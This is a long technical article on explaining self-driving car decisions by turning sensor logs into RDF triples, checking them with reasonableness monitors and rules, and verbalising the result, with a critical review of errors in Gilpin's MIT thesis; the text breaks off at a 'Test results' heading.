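# Explaining machine decisions with symbolic triples turned into sentences: how it is done and its limits in safety-critical control

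## What a triple is and what an explanation must do

An autonomous machine such as a self-driving car produces a great deal of internal data, mostly numbers such as wheel speeds, brake pressures, laser distance measurements and neural network scores. Very little of this data helps a person understand why the car braked. One way to explain the decision is to summarise the machine's internal states as short symbolic statements, check the statements against written rules, and turn the result into ordinary sentences. Leilani Gilpin, Gerald Jay Sussman and Lalana Kagal developed this method most fully at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with cars as their main case. The longest account is Gilpin's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), which covers topics from raw vehicle logs to disagreements between a car's sensors.

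### A wall crossing the street

Suppose the vision system in a car describes the scene ahead as "a wall crossing the street". A person sees at once that this is wrong, but a program has to get there by steps. Gilpin (2019), in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, uses this very phrase. A small parser picks out the noun phrases and the verb and writes them down as eight statements, given here with the computer notation simplified:

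| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| my_actor | is a | Subject |
| my_actor | phrase | "a wall" |
| my_object | is a | Object |
| my_object | phrase | "the street" |
| move | is a | Move |
| move | actor | my_actor |
| move | object | my_object |
| move | verb | "cross" |

Each row is a triple, a statement made up of a subject, a relation and an object. (In the right-hand column, "Subject" and "Object" instead refer to grammatical roles in the phrase about the wall.) The format is the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for writing data as triples. In W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a set of triples forms a graph, with subjects and objects as the nodes and relations as the arrows between them. A name that occurs in two triples is one node, so a program can get from the move to its actor, and from the actor to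 the words "a wall".

The table doesn't specify what a wall can do, so the program also needs an ontology and some facts. An ontology defines the terms for the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate, for instance that a Move has an actor. For driving, Gilpin adds actions such as yield, stop and turn, and circumstances such as traffic lights, pedestrians and weather. The facts come from ConceptNet, a freely available network of common-sense knowledge. The relevant fact here is that a wall is an object, as opposed to a person, an animal or a vehicle.

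A rule has an "if" part, which is a pattern of triples, and a "then" part, which is a new triple to add wherever the pattern matches. A wall crossing the street violates a rule that goes back to Roger Schank, who in 1972 proposed reducing the verbs of natural language to a few basic acts. One of these acts is moving, which requires the actor to be animate or to be propelled by something else. The verb "cross" counts as moving, a wall is not animate, and nothing in the phrase could have pushed it, so a monitoring program marks the report as unreasonable. The output, modeled on Gilpin's sentence about a moving laptop, would be "A wall is an object that cannot move on its own, so a wall crossing the street is unreasonable." The first half of that sentence comes from the fact, the second half comes from the verdict, and the word "so" reflects the rule that connects them.

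### Statements about statements

The wall example involves only one moment, but a car's log covers thousands, which are difficult to represent with plain triples. The triple (car, moving, fast) does not include a time, and W3C describes the RDF data model as atemporal, meaning that a graph is a static snapshot. Yet Gilpin's rule for passenger safety compares two successive states of the car, *s* and *t*, so it has to express "at time *s*, the car was moving at velocity *v*". Her logical notation writes this as ((self, moving, *v*), state, *s*), a triple whose subject is itself a triple. RDF did not allow this when she wrote. The same problem arises whenever a log has to record who made a claim or how far to trust it.

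The wall log already contains one way around the problem. It records the crossing as an event named "move" and links the actor, the object and the verb to that name. A time could be linked to it as well. But this turns "the wall crosses the street" from one triple into several, and every temporary state of the car would need the same treatment.

Gilpin instead gives each triple an index in a table, so that row 18 can hold a statement about row 17. This is easy to build, but only a program that knows the convention can interpret the numbers. Quads, which the RDF standard has allowed since 2014, do a similar job. A quad is a triple with a fourth element that names the graph it belongs to, as in (car, moving, fast, snapshot_s). Other triples can then give snapshot_s a time. Quads suit a log recorded in snapshots, because all the statements true at one instant share a graph. They are clumsier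 for commenting on a single statement, because that statement then needs its own graph.

RDF 1.2 deals with the problem directly. It lets a whole triple stand as the object of another triple, and W3C calls a triple used in this way a triple term. Since it may stand only in the object's place, Gilpin's notation would still not be legal as written. A go-between, the reifier, carries the extra information:

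- (r1, reifies, (car, moving, fast))
- (r1, atState, s)

Here r1 is the reifier, "reifies" is a relation the standard provides, and "atState" is one the builder of the log would define.

For explanations, the more useful property of a triple term may be that it isn't asserted as true unless the same triple also appears in the graph in its own right. A log can therefore record that the vision system reported (wall, crosses, street) without asserting that a wall crossed the street, and can also record a contradictory report from another sensor. *ttr note*, a technical note on RDF 1.2, lists claims, evidence trails, time-bounded validity, conflicts and multiple sources as reasons for introducing triple terms. Most of these reasons apply to logging conflicting reports from a car's sensors.

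The RDF 1.2 standard was not quite finished in 2026. On 7 April, W3C published the documents on concepts and on semantics as Candidate Recommendations, the stage at which it collects experience from people who implement a specification. Lassila (2026) told the working group's mailing list that they were the first two of the set to get that far, after more than three years of work. W3C requires at least two independent implementations that pass each test in the semantics document's suite before that document can leave this stage. In July the working group added a draft guide to the changes, which CADE's *W3C publishes draft guide to changes in RDF 1.2* (2026) describes as informative only. In late August RDF 1.1 was still the latest full Recommendation. The RDF4J toolkit already supports triple terms and the matching query syntax, according to its *RDF 1.2 Triple Terms and SPARQL 1.2*. Someone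 starting a system now can reasonably use them, with a small risk that details will still change. Data written for RDF 1.1 remains valid under 1.2.

### Three readers

Cars have long had a "check engine" light, which is a poor explanation because it signals only that something may be wrong. In *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, a 2018 talk, Gilpin describes a car that overheated on the highway on her way to university. A loose antifreeze cap had let the pressure in the cooling system drop, and very hot liquid escaped and melted a tyre. Maintenance the week before had caused the fault.

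The driver in this story needed a one-line explanation before setting off, preferably with advice on what to do. In *The Car Can Explain!*, their statement of the MIT project, Sussman and Kagal ask that explanations be simple enough for even distracted users to follow. This is a strict requirement, because the driver who most needs an explanation may be the one whose car has just taken over the steering.

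Investigators come later and have more time. Police, insurers and the people harmed in an accident want to know who or what is accountable. In the overheating case, that means tracing the causes back past the tyre and the coolant to the garage. They need times, sources, and what the human and the machine each contributed, in enough detail for someone else to check the account.

The third reader is another part of the same machine, and Gilpin considers this use the novel one. A braking controller needs triples in a vocabulary it shares with the component that wrote them, and a conclusion it can act on. In one of her simulations, the monitor around the vision system passes on (monitor, recommend, discount), and the component that weighs the car's subsystems uses this to give the vision system's labels less weight. It makes sense to produce the sentence last because all three readers can use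 the triples, whereas a program that received only the English would have to parse it back into triples.

The driver's needs conflict with the investigator's. *Explaining Explanations*, a 2018 paper by Gilpin, David Bau and colleagues, calls the two aims interpretability and completeness. An interpretable explanation describes the system's internals in a way that a person can understand. A complete one describes the system's operation accurately, and is more complete the more situations it allows someone to anticipate. A full list of a neural network's parameters and operations would be perfectly complete but useless to a driver. *Explaining Explanations* recommends judging a method across the whole range from most interpretable to most complete. It also raises the ethical concern that users may trust a simplified explanation precisely because they cannot see what it leaves out.

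Symbolic records ease the conflict by keeping both the short sentence and a dependency record, the stored list of data and rules from which the program derived its conclusion. A reader can start with the sentence and then read as much of the record as they want. However, the record is only as complete as the triples. If a summary has reduced a brake pressure to "increasing", nobody can recover the pressure from the triples, so an investigator will want the raw log kept too.

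### Naming the real cause

The sentence about the wall gives the real reason for the monitor's verdict, since the program derived the verdict from that fact and that rule. It doesn't explain why the network produced the word "wall", because Gilpin's monitor works only from the vision system's output. The network inside may be proprietary or too opaque to inspect. In her thesis, Gilpin calls a description of whether something is right or reasonable a justification, and reserves "explanation" for one that also covers causes, context or consequences. By her definition, the sentence about the wall is a justification.

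Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names what actually caused the decision. The wall sentence is faithful to the monitor's verdict, but it does not explain why the network chose its label. A faithful explanation can also be false about the world. If the fact base had listed walls as animals, the monitor would have accepted the report, and "a wall is an animal, which can move on its own" would have been a faithful explanation of a wrong decision. That explanation would still help an engineer, because it shows which entry needs correcting.

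A post-hoc explanation is produced after the decision by something that took no part in making it. For example, a second program might take the camera image and the network's label and write, "The network detected a tall grey surface moving to the left." This may be correct, as accident investigators' explanations often are, but the program didn't derive it from the network's computation. If the network actually responded to a reflection on the windscreen, the sentence is a rationalisation, a plausible account that fits the behaviour but isn't based on its cause. Readers can't tell this from the wording alone. Checking requires an intervention, such as removing the reflection to see whether the label changes. A later section covers such tests.

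The danger is greater when the decision to be explained is a manoeuvre. Suppose the log holds three true triples: a pedestrian was near, the car was moving fast, and the car braked. A rule joins them into "the car braked because a pedestrian was near". But the planner, the component that chooses the next manoeuvre, may have braked for a red light. The explanation would then be false even though the triples and the dependency record are correct, because the record shows only how the explaining program, which does not include the planner, reached its sentence.

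### Where the method comes from

The methods Gilpin uses are older than self-driving cars. Johan de Kleer's doctoral thesis provided a way to reason about physical systems without exact numbers, in which a quantity is increasing, decreasing, unchanged or changing in an unknown way. Gilpin extends this algebra to brakes, tyres and forces. In 1978 de Kleer, Jon Doyle, Charles Rich, Guy Steele and Sussman described AMORD, a rule-based problem solver that records what each conclusion depends on. Truth maintenance systems keep similar records, so that when a premise is withdrawn, a program can find and withdraw the conclusions that depended on it. AMORD's descendant AIR ("AMORD in RDF"), a rule language on which Kagal also worked, applies the idea to web data, and Gilpin writes her monitors' rules in it. Sussman and Kagal, who supervised Gilpin's thesis, combined these methods and applied them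 to vehicle logs in their project "The Car Can Explain!", which continued earlier work with Hal Abelson and Daniel Weitzner.

### From log to sentence

The whole process takes five steps:

1. The machine records its sensor readings, commands and the outputs of its subsystems, each with a time.
2. A program finds the stretches of the log where something happened and reduces them to qualitative descriptions, which keep the kind or direction of a quantity and drop its exact value. It writes these as triples.
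3. A reasonableness monitor around each subsystem checks the triples against rules and common-sense facts, and stores its verdict with the reasons. The wall fails here.
4. An explanation synthesizer compares the monitors' reasons and decides which subsystem to trust. If the laser sensor has also found a large moving object where the camera reported a wall, the car should discard the label "wall" and still avoid the object.
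5. Verbalisation turns the surviving triples and the rules that fired into sentences for a human reader.

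## Turning sensor logs into qualitative statements

Chapter 3 of Gilpin's thesis covers the first two of these steps for a car that has had an accident, and then how to work out why the car behaved as it did. Gilpin and Yuan first published the method in *Getting Up to Speed on Vehicle Intelligence* (2017). They used a car simulated in the Unity game engine, with tyre friction and some basic internal mechanics. Gilpin drove it around a model highway interchange, inspired by an off-ramp of Route 95 in Massachusetts, and made it skid.

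### What the log contains

The embedded controllers in a modern car (for the brakes, the steering, the engine and so on) exchange their states over an internal network called the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. The simulator writes a log in the same style. Each line has a time, a code for the part of the car, and one or more readings. Every 5 milliseconds the simulator writes a snapshot of nine lines, which comes to 1,800 lines per second. This is one snapshot from the thesis, taken 56.105 seconds into a run, with the codes decoded:

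| Code | Part | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | sideways acceleration | 1.34 |
| 23 | acceleration | 1.34 |
| 25 | steering | 1.07 |
| 30 | brakes | 0.00 |
| B1 | front wheels | 9799.55, 9848.86 |
| B3 | back wheels | 9848.39, 9897.63 |
| 120 | drive mode | 13, 04, 50 |
| 244 | gas pedal | 0.29 |
| GroundTruthXYZ | true position in the simulated world | 4.37, 5.05, 45.25 |

The log lines have no units. In the slides for her 2018 talk, Gilpin decodes wheel readings as kilometres per hour, with values such as 81.83. The reading of 9,799 in this log would be an impossible speed in that unit. It may be in hundredths of a kilometre per hour, which would give a plausible highway speed of about 98 km/h, but this is a guess. Anyone building such a system therefore has to write down what every code and number means before writing any rules.

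### From readings to intervals

The program first smooths the readings with an averaging filter. Without smoothing, a steering reading that jitters between 1.07 and 1.06 would look like a driver turning right and left many times a second. But smoothing also flattens short events. Gilpin doesn't give the filter's width, but if it averaged over 20 snapshots (a tenth of a second), a full press of the brake lasting 20 milliseconds would shrink to a fifth of its height.

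Edge detection then finds the moments when something starts or stops. The program applies a rule for each kind of event to successive snapshots. The car is accelerating if the acceleration reading has gone up since the previous snapshot, turning right if the steering reading has gone up, and turning left if it has gone down. The braking rule tests for a fixed value of the brake reading. Successive snapshots that satisfy the same rule form an interval, such as one of braking or turning right.

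To describe what happened, the program must also work out how the intervals relate in time. Allen (1983) introduced a logic of time based on intervals, and Gilpin uses its relations. Her table shows seven, in which one interval comes before, meets, overlaps, starts, finishes, falls during or equals another. All but the last have an inverse (the inverse of "before" is "after"), which makes thirteen. A reference page from UC Irvine describes the thirteen as distinct and exhaustive, so any two definite intervals have exactly one of these relations. A program can therefore search for "turning during braking" regardless of how long either lasted.

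Gilpin calls a combination worth explaining an "interval of interest". Her summary of the intervals in one skid covers just over 13 seconds:

| Time (after 18:10) | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 25.333 s | GPS | heading 321.16, 60.3 mph |
| 26.500 s | operator | brake 0.35, steer 5.0 |
| 26.560 s | driver assist | brake 0.4 |
| 27.867 s | GPS | heading 353.84, 52.1 mph |
| 29.970 s | operator | brake 0.90, steer 9.3 |
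| 30.010 s | wheel rate monitor | skid |
| 30.040 s | GPS | heading 28.27, 0.0 mph |
| 30.070 s | wheel rate monitor | skid |
| 30.170 s | operator | brake 0.91, steer 6.6 |
| 32.933 s | GPS | heading 129.08, 0.2 mph |
| 35.140 s | operator | brake 0.93, steer 0.0 |
| 35.467 s | GPS | heading 121.52, 0.0 mph |
| 38.670 s | | stopped |

At about 60 mph, the driver braked moderately while steering right, and 60 milliseconds later a driver-assistance system also applied the brakes. After another three and a half seconds, the driver was braking much harder and had turned the wheel further. The first skid report came 40 milliseconds later. In Allen's terms, the skid happened during the braking.

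This already helps an investigator by separating the human's actions from the machine's, but it doesn't yet explain why the tyres lost grip.

### The arithmetic of change

To explain the "why", the program replaces each reading in the interval with a qualitative increment, which gives the sign of the rate of change but not its size. The increment takes one of de Kleer's four values: increasing, decreasing, no change or unknown change.

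The idea comes from electronics, where de Kleer's doctoral thesis, *Causal and Teleological Reasoning in Circuit Recognition*, described how to explain a whole circuit by combining the behaviour of its components. Around 1980 Kenneth Forbus was using qualitative physics to explain to people how a plant worked. In his retrospective, *Qualitative process theory*, he calls de Kleer's version the best available when he started.

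Gilpin's models need to add increments, because several influences often act on the same quantity. The rules follow from ordinary arithmetic with signs:

| + | increasing | decreasing | no change | unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **increasing** | increasing | unknown | increasing | unknown |
| **decreasing** | unknown | decreasing | decreasing | unknown |
| **no change** | increasing | decreasing | no change | unknown |
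| **unknown** | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Increasing plus decreasing gives "unknown" because the result depends on the sizes of the changes, which the program has discarded. If one influence raises a force by 5 units and another lowers it by 3, the force rises. If the numbers are reversed, it falls, and if they are equal, it stays the same. The table also shows that adding anything to an unknown gives "unknown", so a long sum can easily end in "unknown" even when most of its inputs are clear.

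*Causal Reasoning and Rationalization in Electronics* (De Kleer, 1978) describes this problem in circuits. Its program, QUAL, used the same four values to work out how a circuit responds to a changed input. One circuit could have several conflicting causal arguments, and picking the right one required measuring what the circuit actually did. De Kleer called the chosen argument a rationalization because it "explains but does not guarantee the observed behavior". This sense of the word is milder than that of an account that merely sounds right, but the caution applies to any explanation built from signs.

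Gilpin adds three more algebras for cars. One replaces "increasing" and "decreasing" with "tightening" and "loosening", because "the caliper is increasing" is hard to understand. Another attaches a direction (left, right, neutral or unknown) to an increment, usually measured from the car's centre of mass. The last describes position, using front and back as well as left and right. Directions combine much like increments, so left plus neutral is left, and left plus right is unknown.

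### Propagators

Gilpin connects these values in a model of the car using propagators. *The Art of the Propagator* (Radul and Sussman, 2009) describes programming with many small independent machines, called propagators, joined by shared cells. Each cell stores information about one quantity, such as the pressure in a brake line. A propagator is a constraint between cells, and whenever one of them gains information, it computes what follows for the others. Information can go both ways, so a propagator can derive something about an input from what is known about an output.

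A cell has to merge all the information it receives. The *Revised Report on the Propagator Model*, the software's manual, requires this merging to be commutative, associative and idempotent. The result must be the same whatever the order or grouping of the additions, and adding the same information twice must not change it. Log data from different parts of the car can therefore reach the model in any order.

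Merging reports is different from adding effects, though the two are easy to confuse. If braking raises the load on a wheel and turning lowers it, the program adds the two effects and gets "unknown". But if one source reports that the load rose and another that it fell, the reports contradict each other. Gilpin treats such a contradiction as a sign that either the model is inadequate or part of the car has failed. A program that turned every contradiction into "unknown" would hide these problems.

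Her mechanical model covers the brakes, the steering and the engine. The brake side runs from the pedal through the booster and the master cylinder to the anti-lock module. For an ordinary braking interval, she asked the model about the hydraulic pressure in the anti-lock brakes. The answer was "increasing change", and the printout gave these grounds:

- The function was addition.
- The inputs were the front brake pressure and the value from the booster.
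- The premise was the change in the brakes in the interval taken from the log.

The dependency record lets a reader trace the value back to the operation that produced it, then to the inputs, and finally to the data. The software's "explain" command does this recursively, listing everything a cell depends on. Gilpin wrote versions of the commands that print the result in more readable language.

When she also asked about the left front wheel, the model's output was that its rotation was decreasing. The only premise was the wheel change in the same interval, because the wheel speed came straight from the log. So the record shows where the program got the value, but not that the brakes slowed the wheel.

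### Explaining the skid

An oversteering skid happens when the rear tyres lose their grip and the front tyres keep theirs. A driver can cause one by braking during a fast turn. The mechanical model can't explain this because it records only whether the wheels are speeding up or slowing down, and wheels also slow down in a normal stop. In Gilpin's 2018 slides, two log lines with the same time stamp give speeds of 81.83 km/h for the front wheels and 24.24 km/h for the rear wheels. A car's front and rear wheels can't roll at such different speeds unless some of the tyres are slipping, so the gap is a strong clue. But if both speeds are falling, the model records "decreasing" for both and leaves out the gap.

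More physics does not help if it is still only signs. Sussman and Kagal describe another model from the project, a purely qualitative one of the car's motion, and say it lacks the detail to explain skids. The difficulty shows up when one works out the load on each tyre. Braking shifts weight from the back of the car to the front. Turning left shifts weight from the left side to the right. Adding the signs gives the fourth column below, and the last column gives what Gilpin's program printed for a skid:

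| Tyre | Braking | Turning left | Sum of the signs | Printed for the skid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left front | increasing | decreasing | unknown | decreased |
| Right front | increasing | increasing | increasing | increased |
| Left back | decreasing | decreasing | decreasing | decreased |
| Right back | decreasing | increasing | unknown | decreased |

The signs alone determine the statements for two of the four tyres, but not for the right back tyre. That tyre matters most because it is the only one that differs between the skid and the safe left turn, for which Gilpin also printed the forces. In the safe turn, the load on it increased.

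Gilpin fills the gaps with a force model that she calls semi-quantitative. It takes the sideways and lengthways accelerations from the log, calculates the forces on the wheels of an average front-wheel-drive sedan, and converts the results into words. She shows the forces in a diagram rather than as equations. In the textbook approximation, braking with deceleration *d* shifts a load of about *mdh/L* from the rear axle to the front, where *m* is the car's mass, *h* the height of its centre of mass and *L* the distance between the axles. Cornering shifts load sideways in the same way, with the distance between the left and right wheels in place of *L*. The program can then subtract one shift from the other and replace "unknown" with "decreased".

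The model also compares the force on the wheels with a traction threshold, beyond which the tyres lose grip. For the skid, the printed reason is that the force on the rear wheels decreased and its magnitude exceeds this threshold. According to the explanation, the rear wheels lost traction, so the friction between the tyres and the road "MUST HAVE" decreased, and so the normal forces (which press the tyres and the road together) "MUST HAVE" decreased too. It ends with a statement that this is consistent with the accelerometers, and a list of the four tyres.

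This explanation improves on a "skid" warning, but its "so" marks an inference from an observation to its likely cause. In the car, less weight on the rear tyres reduces the available friction, and then the tyres slide. The program works backwards and infers the change in weight from the slide. That inference can fail on a patch of ice, where the rear tyres lose friction with no change in the weight on them. The agreement with the accelerometers is also weaker support than it sounds, because the model calculated the forces from those same accelerations. A faulty accelerometer would lead to a wrong explanation that still agreed with its readings.

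The brake pedal isn't in the printout either. A driver who asked why the car skidded would want to hear "you braked hard in a fast turn". To give that answer, someone has to combine the force explanation with the list of intervals and make sure that both describe the same event. The two examples in the thesis probably come from different runs, because the headings and steering in the skid log above show a right turn, while the printed tyre forces fit a left turn.

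A builder would store each result for the later steps as a triple, such as (right_back_tyre, normalForce, decreasing), and attach its time interval and premises.

### Four simulated runs

The evidence for this method is thin. Gilpin tested it in four simulation runs of the skid, but not on a real vehicle. The chapter shows selected explanations that look right, but gives no count of the skids the program missed or the normal turns it reported as skids. Gilpin and her collaborators also built both the simulator and the models, so the two could agree and still be wrong about a real car if they simplify tyre physics in the same way.

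Gilpin also acknowledges that simulated data can't represent every possible failure. She adds that the mechanical and force models are separate, so the system can't determine whether a car is slowing because of its brakes, a hill or both. The explanations also come after the event, so she says the models would need optimising before a moving car could use them.

Later methods are faster, but they describe the scene around the car rather than its internal workings. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations* (2024) introduces the Qualitative Explainable Graph, which records how the objects in a driving scene relate in space and time and which a program can build in real time. *Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks* (2025) defines an explanation as a set of entries, each containing two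 objects and the spatial relation between them at a given time. In the 2024 work, classifiers score how likely each pair of objects is to have led to an action and use the scores to identify the cause. This approach loses the chain of reasons that a propagator records, because a score does not show how a conclusion was derived.

### How the summary can go wrong

Every step from log to statement loses information, most obviously where a rule applies a threshold. For the safe left turn, the program printed that the force on the right wheels was within the traction threshold and that the car was therefore turning safely. It would print the same words whether the force was half the threshold or just below it. An investigator would want to know which, so the program should store the margin along with the conclusion.

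Leaving out magnitudes can mislead readers even when values are far from any threshold. In the skid log, the driver's braking rose from 0.35 to 0.90 before the skid and from 0.91 to 0.93 after it. The program describes both changes as "increasing", although only the first could have contributed much to the skid. The choice of interval can also hide important changes. Steering rose from 5.0 to 9.3 and then fell to 0.0. If the program compared only the first and last values, it would write "decreasing" and omit the sharp turn just before the tyres lost grip.

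Other errors come from reading a rule backwards. Gilpin points out that pressing the brake pads against a wheel slows it, but a slowing wheel doesn't imply braking, because the car may be going uphill or losing speed to friction. Propagators make this mistake easy, since they can pass deductions in both directions. The same mistake is possible with her tyre model, which links falling tyre pressure to faster rotation because a soft tyre has a smaller radius and turns more often over the same distance. A program that used this link in reverse would conclude that all four tyres were losing pressure whenever the car sped up. A better rule would compare each wheel with the other three.

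A rule can also test something slightly different from what its name suggests. Gilpin's rule for turning left tests whether the steering reading is falling, not where the wheel is pointing. In the skid log, the reading falls from 9.3 to 6.6 to 0.0 as the wheel returns to the centre, so the rule would report a left turn while the car was still swinging right. Comparing headings as plain numbers can also mislead. Between two GPS entries, the heading goes from 353.84 to 28.27 degrees. The car turned about 34 degrees to the right, past north, but a program that simply compared the numbers would write "decreasing". GPS speeds can be unreliable too. The speed reads 0.0 mph more than eight seconds before the log records that the car had stopped, and the heading swings by another 100 degrees in the first three of those seconds.

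Encoding errors are the worst, because everything else depends on the encoding, and the thesis contains an example. In the text, Gilpin describes the brake reading as binary, with 0 for not engaged and 1 for engaged, but her braking rule tests whether the reading equals 0. The caption also says that 0 indicates braking, and the same test appears again in the appendix, so this isn't a typo. The text and the rule can't both be right for the same log. The sample snapshot supports the text, as its brake reading is 0.00 while the gas pedal is at 0.29, which suggests the driver isn't braking. The skid log uses another scale, with brake values between 0.35 and 0.93, so a test for exactly 0 would miss all of them.

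If the text is right and someone runs the rule as printed, the program would find "braking intervals" wherever the driver was not braking. A search for braking during a turn would return the wrong turns, and the mechanical model would start from the wrong stretches of the log. The force model starts from the accelerations, so it might still describe a skid correctly, but only if the program had picked the right interval. The dependency record would not reveal the mistake, because it would correctly trace each conclusion back to a false braking interval.

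Catching this error requires a check against something outside the chain. The simplest is to record a short drive in which someone presses the brake at known times, and see whether the program finds those presses. A builder can also compare the brake signal with other readings. If the gas pedal is down and the speed is rising during most "braking" intervals, the encoding is probably inverted.

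## Checking triples against rules and common sense

Once a subsystem's output is in triples, a program can check whether it makes sense. *Reasonableness Monitors* (Gilpin, 2018) starts from the idea that each part of a machine should be able to explain the behaviour of the parts it cooperates with. If it can't, a part has failed or been subverted, or communication between the parts has broken down. The monitors Gilpin went on to build each judge the output of only one subsystem.

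### From a caption to a verdict

The first of these monitors takes sentences of the kind an image-captioning network writes. One of Gilpin's examples, "a mailbox crossed the street", goes through five steps:

1. A parser tags each word with its part of speech and groups the words into phrases. It finds an actor ("a mailbox"), a verb ("crossed") and a second noun phrase ("the street").
2. The program reduces the verb to "cross" and looks for the basic act it belongs to. It follows "is a" links in ConceptNet to the nearest anchor point, a common word that Gilpin chose to represent an act. "Cross" leads to the act MOVE, whose anchor points are "move", "action" and "go".
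3. A similar search sorts the actor into a category such as person, animal, vehicle or object. A mailbox is an object.
4. The program looks up whether an object may perform MOVE. It may not, so the sentence contains a contradiction.
5. The program collects the facts and the broken constraint and puts them into a sentence. On the pattern of Gilpin's other examples, this would be "A mailbox is an object that cannot move on its own ..."

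Schank's acts include mental ones, but Gilpin used only the six physical ones, because captions describe visible actions. She then merged two of them, moving a part of one's body and changing place, because she had trouble finding ConceptNet entries that separate them. That left MOVE, PROPEL (apply a force), GRASP, INGEST (take in, as in eating) and EXPEL (the reverse). Her constraints fit into a small table, given here without an unexplained category called "confusion":

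| Category | Acts it may perform | Acts it may undergo |
|---|---|---|
| person | all five | GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL |
| animal | all five | all except EXPEL |
| vehicle | all five | MOVE, PROPEL |
| object | GRASP | all except EXPEL |
| plant | none | all except EXPEL |
| weather | PROPEL | none |
| place | none | none |

The right-hand column catches sentences like "a man pushes the wind". A man may PROPEL things, but wind isn't something that anyone can push.

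Adding "in a hurricane" to the mailbox sentence reverses the verdict. The parser stores the phrase as context, and the program checks whether that context could make an unreasonable sentence reasonable. The program has a fixed list of extreme conditions (hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods) for which it doesn't consult ConceptNet. Since a hurricane can push things, the act changes from MOVE to PROPEL, and Gilpin writes that the mailbox satisfies the constraints for PROPEL. According to her table, it satisfies them only as the thing pushed, so the hurricane must become the actor.

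The program doesn't check whether there is a hurricane. A network that wrongly reports a moving mailbox could also wrongly report a hurricane, and the program would then accept the mailbox error it would otherwise reject. It would also accept a report that the wall from the first section was crossing the street if the caption mentioned an earthquake.

A table this small is easy to inspect, and some of its entries are odd. No category may undergo EXPEL, so the monitor should reject "a truck expelled smoke". Vehicles may INGEST and objects may undergo INGEST, so "a truck ate a sandwich" should pass. The code that assigns categories can also make mistakes. If a noun phrase contains the name of a category, the code assigns that category without looking the phrase up in ConceptNet, so it classes a stuffed animal as an animal, and the rules allow animals to cross the street on their own.

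### Rules from a driving handbook

A later version of the monitor also checks a planner's proposed actions. Gilpin and Kagal (2019), in *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, require every log to be in RDF and every rule in AIR, so that different applications can share them. The planner's log records the car's previous state and its planned next state, including the colour of any traffic light and any pedestrians or other objects in the road.

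An AIR rule can have an "else" branch as well as a "then" branch. Each branch can add a triple, for instance that the car complies with the safe-driving policy, and can include a description written by the rule's author. When rules fire, a short program joins their descriptions into a sentence such as "Since there is a pedestrian in the road, move is unreasonable."

The driving rules come from the Massachusetts driver's handbook. Gilpin wrote a script that picked out sentences containing "if", "then", "else" or "because" as probable rules, and a parser turned them into AIR. This produced 221 rules, which she checked by hand and cut to 90. She doesn't say why she dropped the other 131, and the thesis prints only a few of the 90. The script in its appendix does less than the text describes, as it only counts sentences that contain "if".

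A keyword search misses any rule phrased as an order, such as "Always stop for a school bus with flashing lights". A state handbook can also be wrong for a particular street. Massachusetts allows drivers to turn right on a red light, but Gilpin notes that most intersections in greater Boston ban it.

Language models can now extract rules from text, but some of those rules are invented or incomplete. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that drew 3,896 rules from 115 company guideline documents and invented 3.2% of them. An automatic check sent 28.6% to people for review, mostly because a rule covered the main case but missed the edge conditions. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) reports that some traffic laws don't state the precise conditions under which they apply, so a model can't extract precise rules from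 them.

Gilpin also tried learning rules from a log of errors. A small robot car drove past coloured cones that stood for traffic lights, through 15 sequences with three runs each. When the same error appeared more than once, the program wrote a rule to accept it. In the paper's example, "red appeared after green" occurs twice, and the new rule treats that sequence as compliant. To keep out dangerous rules, the program scored the sentiment of each error's text and rejected any that was negative. But "I saw a car run a red light" scored 0.0, which is neutral and therefore acceptable. Gilpin warns that a car which often sees emergency vehicles drive through red lights must not learn to do the same, and she concludes that a person would have to verify the rules.

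### The pedestrian rule

Rules in this form are supposed to be easy to audit because people can read them. The rule about pedestrians is a good test of this because it exists in two versions. In Gilpin's 2019 paper, a pedestrian in the car's path makes the car non-compliant with the safe-driving policy, and a clear path makes it compliant. Chapter 4 of Gilpin's thesis reverses these outcomes, but its appendix gives the 2019 version.

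Neither version is right, because neither tests what the car is doing. This table compares them with the verdicts one would want:

| Pedestrian in path? | Car's next action | Desired verdict | 2019 version | Chapter 4 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | move | violates | violates | complies |
| yes | stop | complies | violates | complies |
| no | move | complies | complies | violates |
| no | stop | complies | complies | violates |

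The 2019 version gets three of the four cases right, and the chapter 4 version gets one. The case the 2019 version gets wrong is common. In a sample log from the thesis, a car has stopped at a red light with a man and a woman in its path, and the rule would flag the car for breaking the policy.

However, it would do so only if it matched the log. The rule's pattern contains "some_pedestrian", while the log contains "some_pedestrians". Unless a declaration elsewhere links the two names or makes the first a variable, the pattern matches nothing. The "else" branch then runs, and its description is "No obstructions".

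The chapter 4 version also has a description that doesn't match its pattern. The description is "There is a pedestrian", but the pattern mentions only an event in the path of something. The two can disagree because the author writes them separately. An explanation assembled from descriptions can therefore misreport the rule that fired, even though every part of the system is symbolic.

The reversal may have come from a template. The rule the learning program generated in the cone experiment also puts "compliant" after "then" and "non-compliant" after "else".

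These faults can be found because the rules are written out. Anyone who compares the listings can spot the reversal in a few minutes, which nobody could do with the weights of a neural network. But the mistake still got into print, and the listings don't show which version ran in the experiments. Gilpin's monitor passed a test, described below, in which the right verdict depended on whether the car moved or stopped. Neither printed rule could have passed it alone, so the tested program must have contained something more. An auditor should therefore get the rule file that the machine ran and try it on cases with known answers, such as the four in the table.

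A newer check translates each rule back into a sentence and compares it with the source text. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) applies this to rules about who may use which data. The errors inserted for testing include permissions turned into prohibitions, much like the error in the pedestrian rule. On the system's real output for 714 sentences, back-translation and some other rule checks sent 73 sentences to a person and found 24 of the 31 errors. Translated back, the chapter 4 rule would read "If something is in the car's path, the car complies with the policy, and otherwise it does not," which most reviewers would reject.

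### Test results

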